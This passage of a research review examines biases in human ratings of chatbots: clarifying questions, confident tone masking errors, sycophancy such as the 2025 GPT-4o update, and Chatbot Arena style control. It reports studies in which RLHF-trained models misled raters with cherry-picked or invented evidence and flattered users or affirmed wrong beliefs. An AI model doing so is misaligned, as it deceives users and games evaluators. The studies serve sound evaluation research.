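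Evidence from current chatbots is harder to interpret because those that ask questions usually differ in other ways too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two Google chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained to seek more information. This version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard model.

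People found the version that asked questions more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation than the standard model. But when they had to say which they would choose for a future topic, they showed no clear preference. The version that asked questions also showed them in one column and its best answer so far in another, while the standard model used a single column. The ratings therefore reflect the combined effect of the questions, the more personal answers and the layout.

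Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, controlled the answers much more closely. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the rest answered none. The software then assembled a reply from paragraphs written in advance. Reply length and waiting time were about the same in both groups. Two of the three replies each person saw broke one of the requirements.

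| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Usefulness of the reply (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance, and ratings of trust did not clearly differ either. But 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final reply more. Asking people how a question affected them is evidently no substitute for comparing them with a group that wasn't asked.

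The most important result for rating bias is that these participants were more willing to use a reply that broke their own requirements. In one case, a participant who wanted to install a lock without help, and needed it installed within one week, might get a reply that respected the first requirement but recommended a lock whose bracket took two weeks to arrive.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of asking. People who had answered questions got replies that followed their preferences, while the other group got options chosen at random. Higher ratings from the first group may therefore be deserved, because the replies suited them better.

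Each reply had three paragraphs, and the questions covered only two of them. For the third, the software picked an option at random, as it did for the group without questions. When the fault was in that paragraph, people accepted the paragraph 59% of the time, compared with 57% in the group without questions. When it was in a paragraph that a question had covered, they accepted it 72% of the time. Being asked therefore did little to make people accept faults elsewhere in the reply. Zheng and colleagues point out that their design cannot show whether, in the paragraphs covered, the question made the matter feel settled or the matching preference made the paragraph look right.

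### Questions at the end of an answer

Chatbots also ask closing questions, such as "Would you like a weekly plan?" In a single-turn vote, a closing question should be less likely to lose the chatbot the vote than a clarifying question asked before answering, since the rater already has an answer to judge. Raters might also credit the chatbot for showing interest without making them wait for an answer.

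People may not treat a chatbot's question as a real one, however. In an earlier round of interviews, Sayres and colleagues tested a chatbot that put questions at the end of long answers, and sometimes in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some did not notice the questions or did not think they were needed for a good answer, and one took them as rhetorical. Six of the ten still preferred this chatbot to the standard model, which suggests that people don't have to answer a chatbot's questions to like it. But the group was very small, and the chatbots differed in other ways.

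In a previous round, a chatbot asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten participants answered some of its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered first. Results for one kind of question may therefore not apply to the other.

### How to isolate the effect of asking

The clearest test would give two groups the same answer, but first ask one group a question that adds no information. Suppose a smart lock is easy to install and its price includes a fitter. The chatbot could ask one group, "Will you fit it yourself or have someone fit it?" and then recommend that lock in the same words whatever they say. The other group would get the same recommendation without the question. If the first group rated the chatbot as more competent, the difference would be a rating bias, because the question had no effect on the recommendation.

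The question has to seem worth asking, and the chatbot's answer has to suit either reply from the user. Some of Tix's participants complained when a document did not reflect what they had told the software. A question with no visible purpose could lower the rating for the same reason. Both groups should wait equally long. A third group could just press a button to continue, which would show whether any extra step has the same effect.

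A crossed design could also measure the value of a more suitable answer. All participants would state their preferences in a questionnaire before using the chatbot. The researchers would then independently vary whether the chatbot asked about those preferences and whether its answer followed them.

Either experiment would need to be large. Zheng and colleagues, with 90 people in each group, found a gap of about half a point in how well people felt understood. If half of that gap came from asking alone, a study with similar variation in ratings would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that half.

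## Confident answers that contain errors

Many of the people who chose a smart lock accepted a faulty reply even though they could check it against their list of requirements. Raters judging whether an answer is true usually have no such list, and looking up the facts takes time, so they may go by how sure the answer sounds.

Researchers use "assertiveness" to mean how confidently an answer is worded. "The bridge opened in 1932" is more assertive than "I think the bridge may have opened in 1932", although both give the same date. If the date is wrong, a rater checking facts should mark an error in both.

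### The same tasks in different tones

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions set the tone. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious, uncertain answer. A third asked for simple words suitable for a child, and a fourth for an expert's technical language. With a baseline, this produced 1,500 answers across five versions.

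Three separate groups of crowd raters, people who do small paid tasks online, then judged the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

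The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing an error, excluding refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as when a summary changes a figure from the article.

| Version | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
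| High assertiveness | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Low complexity | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| High complexity | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The crowd under-reported both types of error in every version, most of all in assertive answers. It reported factual errors in assertive answers at about an eleventh of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious answers. The crowd found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found about twice the rate of factual errors in those as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

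Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd reported, but it seemed to make repetition harder to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, while the crowd found it in only 3.2%.

The raters could have looked up the facts, and their instructions suggested using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

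The comparison is limited because the researchers who did the careful checking knew what they were testing, and because each of their percentages rests on only about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight errors. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and may have chosen different facts when they did answer.

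An earlier part of the study suggests that raters struggle to judge an answer's factual accuracy separately from its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. This is consistent with the halo effect. Factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

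### What training on preferences does

More assertive answers tended to get higher scores for quality, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But if raters reward assertiveness, a model trained on their preferences should become more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes chatbots sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command. However, the two models differed in size and training data, and Cohere had also used preference scores to train Command, by a different method.

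In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same model before and after training. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama 2 model to produce answers that a program, itself trained on Chatbot Arena votes, predicted would win votes. Thirty-five raters judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Training raised the share of answers that raters accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the answers before and 70.2% after.

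Raters' comments suggest that the trained model supported its wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The training therefore made errors harder to catch, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this effect came from an assertive tone.

### Factual errors compared with short or ungrammatical answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put mistakes into the answers, whereas the models in the experiments above made their own. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, with spelling mistakes and with poor grammar. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The researchers reviewed every answer and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

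Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

The 377 crowd raters made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. Another 20 people judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji call them experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The table gives the resulting Elo scores.

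| Type of answer | Crowd, long | Experts, long | Crowd, short | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1002 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 952 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 937 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 941 | 986 |
| Poor grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 921 | 855 |

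By the Elo formula, with ties counted as half a win, a long correct answer should get 59% of the crowd's votes and 83% of the experts' votes against a long answer with major factual errors. The crowd preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one by 58% to 42%, while the experts preferred the short correct one by 69% to 31%.

The crowd penalized poor grammar about as much as major factual errors. The experts strongly preferred a factually correct answer with poor grammar to one with major factual errors, and the correct answer should win 78% of their votes. Wu and Aji conclude that raters are more forgiving of factual errors than of brevity or poor grammar. This describes the crowd fairly well, but it describes the experts only when the factual errors were minor. The experts' scores are rough because they are based on about 33 comparisons per version.

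AI judges had a different weakness. GPT-4 scored the long answers with poor grammar at 771, below those with major factual errors at 861.

### Newer studies of confidence and competence

Wu and Aji published their study in 2025, but the answers in it date from 2023, as do most of the models that Hosking and colleagues tested. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, so the error rates in these studies are out of date. Lower error rates don't show whether raters still believe confident answers.

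The largest recent experiment suggests that they do, though the effect is small. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one. About 4,100 also saw a randomly assigned sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase like "Plant experts agree".

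On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those with low confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. A randomly assigned sign of confidence therefore affected the ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

The advantage disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Correctness then mattered far more than any label, and trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same pattern in research on human speakers, who persuade people by sounding confident but lose credibility if they prove wrong. Sounding sure should therefore help a chatbot most when people rate it before checking the answer.

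Other aspects of style may matter more for competence ratings. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with 360 participants, a rational style of reasoning raised perceived competence by 0.36 points and a pessimistic attitude lowered it by 0.37. An authoritative style did not affect trust.

A student experiment with 24 participants found a larger effect of certainty. They rated a chatbot's competence at 3.40 out of 5 when it sounded certain and 2.75 when it hedged in the first person. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the students recruited participants through people they knew.

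### When confidence is a reasonable cue

Raters can reasonably trust a confident answer if the chatbot sounds sure mainly when it is right. Researchers call a chatbot calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated chatbot gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them should be correct.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Each says "I'm sure" 60 times, which users take to mean 90% confidence, and "I'm not sure" 40 times, which they take to mean 40%.

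| | Calibrated chatbot | Uncalibrated chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 54 right, 6 wrong | 42 right, 18 wrong |
| "I'm not sure" | 16 right, 24 wrong | 28 right, 12 wrong |

A rater who accepts every sure answer and rejects every unsure one judges 78 of the calibrated chatbot's answers correctly (54 + 24), compared with 70 for a rater who accepts everything. With the uncalibrated chatbot, the same rule gives only 54 correct judgements (42 + 12).

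A standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0 for the first chatbot. For the second it is

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.24

Tone can bias a comparison between chatbots even when one of them is well calibrated. A third chatbot might also get 70 answers right but say "I'm sure" every time. If confidence raises ratings, this chatbot will score higher than the calibrated one, although it is no more accurate and doesn't warn users when it might be wrong.

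Confidence is therefore a fair cue only to the extent that a chatbot's wording tracks its accuracy, and the evidence on this is mostly discouraging. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express their certainty. About 15% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the two Llama models. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, while the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording.

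Part of the problem is how models express confidence in words. Users normally can't see a model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that internal confidence was only weakly related to how assertive people thought the model sounded.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether better wording would help. Across their experiments, 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between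 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6.

Some participants instead read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. They believed answers more when the wording sounded surer. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Raters can evidently use expressed confidence well when it is informative. However, the participants' own answers became no more accurate.

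*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar benefit from hedging. 210 people read messages about placing puzzle pieces and rated how likely each placement was to be correct, from 0 to 100. With generic messages, right and wrong placements got almost the same ratings. The gap grew to 16.8 points when the messages described the piece, and to 27.7 when they also hedged. Hedging doesn't always help this much, though. The gap was only 8.8 points for another set of messages, which the paper calls "self-hedged".

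### How to catch more errors

One remedy is to check facts separately from the preference vote. Adding an accuracy question to the same form is probably not enough. When Wu and Aji asked crowd raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, they still gave short answers with major factual errors almost the same accuracy score (955) as short correct ones (963). In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) also found that evaluators mixed up criteria such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser.

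A better approach is to have one group of people vote on whole answers and a different group check claims. The second group checks single claims, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, with enough time and with words such as "definitely" and "perhaps" removed. If the same people did both, checking claims would affect their votes. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just been looking for errors gave them more weight in their quality scores.

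Fact-checkers also need to know the subject. Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no specialist knowledge. When they rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, suggests that experts in fields where answers are easy to verify are more likely to spot mistakes and object to them.

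Developers should test raters' knowledge instead of asking them about it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who rated their own familiarity higher did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

Researchers can plant errors in answers to measure how many raters miss. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which four of ten statements about data contained errors based on common AI mistakes, such as misreading a correct calculation. To measure the effect of tone as well, researchers can borrow the design of *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which randomly assigns hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations with and without errors. The wordings differ only in terms such as "might" and "definitely", which avoids the changes in content that complicate the results of Hosking and colleagues.

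The test needs error-free answers too, because a hedged tone may simply make raters suspicious of everything. Suppose raters see 50 flawed and 50 error-free answers in each tone:

| Tone | Flawed answers flagged | Error-free answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Hedged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Raters catch more errors in the hedged answers than in the confident ones, but they also raise more false alarms. The difference between the rate of caught errors and the rate of false alarms is 30 percentage points for both tones.

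These rates can also correct a comparison between chatbots. If a share t of a confident chatbot's answers contain errors, raters will flag

0.4t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.3t

of them. For a hedging chatbot, the figure is 0.3 + 0.3t. If both make errors in 20% of their answers, raters will flag 16% of the confident chatbot's answers and 36% of the hedging one's. Solving each equation for t gives the true 20% for both, provided that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the chatbots' own.

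## Chatbots that agree with the rater or flatter them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

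### How user approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly with reward signals, which score their answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

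OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. An A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users, suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

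The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs data because it measured much the same thing, relying on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well when similar users test it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures. The update combined several changes, so the case does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

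### Ratings of advice that takes the user's side

There is evidence that raters sometimes prefer false answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people can prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful, as Naveed and Fain (2026) note in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first two used personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and included only cases in which the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either approved of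 their actions or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
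| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

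The imagined conflicts are clearer evidence of rating bias than the real ones, because the sycophantic replies contradicted the judgement of many uninvolved people. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

Friendliness does not explain the preference for approving replies. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested approving and disapproving replies, each in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no clear effect on quality ratings.

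The experiments did not include a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore mean that raters reward approval, punish criticism or do both.

Naveed and Fain offer some evidence that criticism matters more. They used different instructions to create four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and first tested them without human participants. The baseline had no special instructions, the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

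| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Answered correctly when the user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four chatbots, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions clearly higher than the baseline.

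This suggests that raters punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. However, the baseline already agreed with users most of the time, which left little room for improvement. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

The low ratings for the objective version do not prove that people disliked accuracy. Policy questions have no agreed answer, so participants had little chance to see that it was more accurate. The final emails are a better check. An AI grader that was not told which chatbot each person had used found no clear difference in their quality, so people who were less satisfied with their chatbot had apparently not received worse help.

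### Agreement about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied conversations about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, gives details of each:

- In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with one that challenged them and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.
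- The second had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.
- The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the chatbot without instructions and varied whether the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots provided facts.

People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more than the disagreeable ones and more often chose to talk to them. They considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

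The ratings of bias are an especially unreliable measure of the chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot argues for gun control with users who support it and against gun control with users who oppose it. If both groups call the chatbot unbiased, they are rating its agreement with them rather than its balance.

In the third experiment, validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot might therefore be able to validate users and still give them facts from both sides, but the experiment did not test this combination.

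These chatbots adapted to each user's opinion, whereas Eder and colleagues assigned theirs a side in advance. In that experiment, a match in opinion raised ratings of trust and warmth as well as competence:

- **Competence:** an increase of one standard deviation in opinion match went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations.
- **Trust:** the corresponding rise was 0.22.
- **Warmth:** ratings were also higher when opinions matched, with a reported correlation of 0.26.

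Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's did not improve ratings. Introverts and extroverts gave the outgoing chatbot similar ratings, but introverts rated the reserved chatbot as less competent and less trustworthy than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

Participants were also poor judges of how much a chatbot had influenced them. They rated chatbots that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to chatbots that disagreed. Some of this change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like persuasion by the other side. Even so, the ratings of persuasiveness were a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after the conversation.

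### A warm manner

A chatbot's tone can make it seem warm even if it doesn't agree with the rater. Eder and colleagues found that people rated an outgoing chatbot 0.39 points warmer than a reserved one on a five-point scale, but only 0.08 points more competent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any halo effect from warmth to competence was small.

A warm tone may still make people more willing to accept an answer. *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its suggestions were wrong. For example, it named Venezuela instead of Colombia as the South American country second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. About half the participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening words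 "Amazing question!" Everyone could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The odds rose almost as much when it was right, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have increased agreement in general, not just agreement with errors. It had no clear effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked the answers.

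General trust in chatbots better predicted who checked the chatbot's answers. People with more trust were less likely to visit other websites and more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. But the researchers measured this trust after the quiz, so the quiz may have affected it. Their results do not show whether the warm chatbot made people more trusting.

Training a chatbot to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, then compared the warm models with the originals on questions with known answers (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026).

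| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| No added personal context | 7.4 percentage points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 points |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief, for example when the user asked for the capital of France and added that they thought it was London.

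To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points higher to 13 lower than the originals', depending on the model and task. Warmth is therefore the likely cause of the warm models' extra errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

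The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem, especially if raters liked the new tone. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models on rewritten replies, not ratings, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy a developer would lose by training on raters' preferences.

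### When agreement is deserved

A good chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so agreement is not always sycophancy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, a test that counts two kinds of change in a chatbot's answer as sycophantic. In "regressive" sycophancy, the chatbot adopts a user's mistake, and in "progressive" sycophancy, it accepts a correct answer from the user. By this count, 58% of interactions were sycophantic, including some in which the chatbot ended up with the right answer.

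Raters may also have good reason to trust a chatbot that agrees with them. Suppose a rater and a chatbot independently answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 70 right.

| | Number of questions | Chatbot is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 58 | 49 (84%) |
| They disagree | 42 | 21 (50%) |

The rater can reasonably have more confidence in an answer when the chatbot agrees, but only if the chatbot reaches its answers independently. A second chatbot that repeats the rater's answers would also get 70 right, and the rater would agree with it every time, which would make it look better than the independent chatbot. But it would never correct a mistake, whereas the independent chatbot gives the right answer to 21 of the 30 questions that the rater gets wrong.

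A chatbot that usually agrees with users can still inform them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 decision tasks, in all of which the standard chatbot was more likely to agree with users than disagree. Yet after talking to it, people who had initially leaned in opposite directions differed less in their beliefs about what others would choose. The gap shrank by a small amount, 0.11 standard deviations, compared with people who had no such chat. This result does not show whether users made better decisions themselves.

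Warmth can also be part of good help, particularly for someone who wants comfort. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim and seven colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic style when given a choice. Their main reason was that it made them feel understood, not that it gave better advice. A high score for feeling understood may therefore be accurate, but it doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

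### Giving opposing raters the same answer

To measure how much agreement affects ratings, researchers can show the same answer to people with opposing opinions. A test with fixed answers would have three steps:

1. Ask raters for their opinions on several topics, so that the topic of interest does not stand out.
2. Write one answer for each side of that topic, with similar length, tone and strength of evidence.
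3. Randomly give each rater one of the two answers and ask how competent it seems.

Suppose the average ratings on a five-point scale are as follows:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in favour | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Answer against | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The effect of a match, m, is the average rating when opinions match minus the average when they do not:

m = (4.3 + 4.0)/2 − (3.5 + 3.6)/2 = 0.60

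Using both answers matters because one group may give more generous ratings overall. The gap between supporters and opponents would be 0.8 points using only the answer in favour, and 0.4 using only the answer against. Supporters' ratings are 0.2 points higher overall, which inflates the first gap and reduces the second. The calculation above cancels out this difference, along with any difference in quality between the answers. In this example, the answer in favour is slightly better, averaging 3.9 across the two groups compared with 3.8.

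If the effect were as strong as the one Eder and colleagues found for competence, a study would need about 200 raters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers cannot tell from a match effect on a political topic which group is judging badly, but questions with known answers can help. They could show a correct and an incorrect answer about a common myth to people who believe it and people who do not. If believers rate the incorrect answer as more accurate, they are mistaken, and the size of the gap shows how strongly the myth affects their ratings.

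Recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents is not enough to make a comparison between chatbots fair. A chatbot that always argues for the same side agrees with half of the raters, so its average rating rises by m/2, or 0.3 points in the example. A sycophantic chatbot takes each rater's side, so its average rises by the full m, or 0.6 points. It would therefore lead by 0.3 points even if its answers were no better.

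Researchers can remove the advantage a chatbot gains by agreeing with its rater. To do this, they save each chatbot's replies, cut remarks that make sense only to the original user, and show every reply to one rater who shares its view and one who opposes it. Every chatbot is then rated equally often by people who agree with it and people who don't.

This swap does not measure the effect of flattery, since supporters and opponents may both enjoy a compliment. To do that, researchers could add a line of praise to half of a set of otherwise identical answers, then have both the recipients and outsiders rate the answers for accuracy. If the praise raised only the recipients' ratings, those ratings would partly reflect the pleasure of being praised.

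## Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena votes

Length and formatting are easier to measure automatically than flattery. A program can count an answer's words, headings and bold phrases, but it can't easily distinguish flattery from a deserved compliment. A leaderboard's operators can therefore use existing votes to estimate how much length and formatting affect a chatbot's rank. Chatbot Arena published such an estimate in August 2024, after a small model ranked surprisingly high.

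### Why GPT-4o-mini prompted an analysis

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two unnamed models' answers to their own prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place there with much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, was only 16th. *Does style matter?*, by the LMSYS researchers who ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini did so well and Claude so badly when people's everyday experience suggested otherwise.

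Style was a suspected influence on Chatbot Arena votes. Chatbots write in Markdown, a simple notation that the website turns into headings, lists and bold text. Visitors can see at a glance which of two answers is longer and better laid out, so a model with weak content and an attractive layout could beat a more accurate model that writes short, plain answers.

Filtering out bad votes doesn't solve this problem. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters that the site introduced or strengthened in 2025. One limits how many votes count for very common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name, and a third removes people whose voting looks arbitrary. None of the three excludes people who sincerely prefer long answers.

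### How style control works

To account for style, LMSYS added four features to the Bradley–Terry model, which normally predicts each vote from the two chatbots' strengths alone. The features were the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases.

For a battle between models A and B, let f_A be the amount of one feature in A's answer and f_B the amount in B's. The proportional difference is

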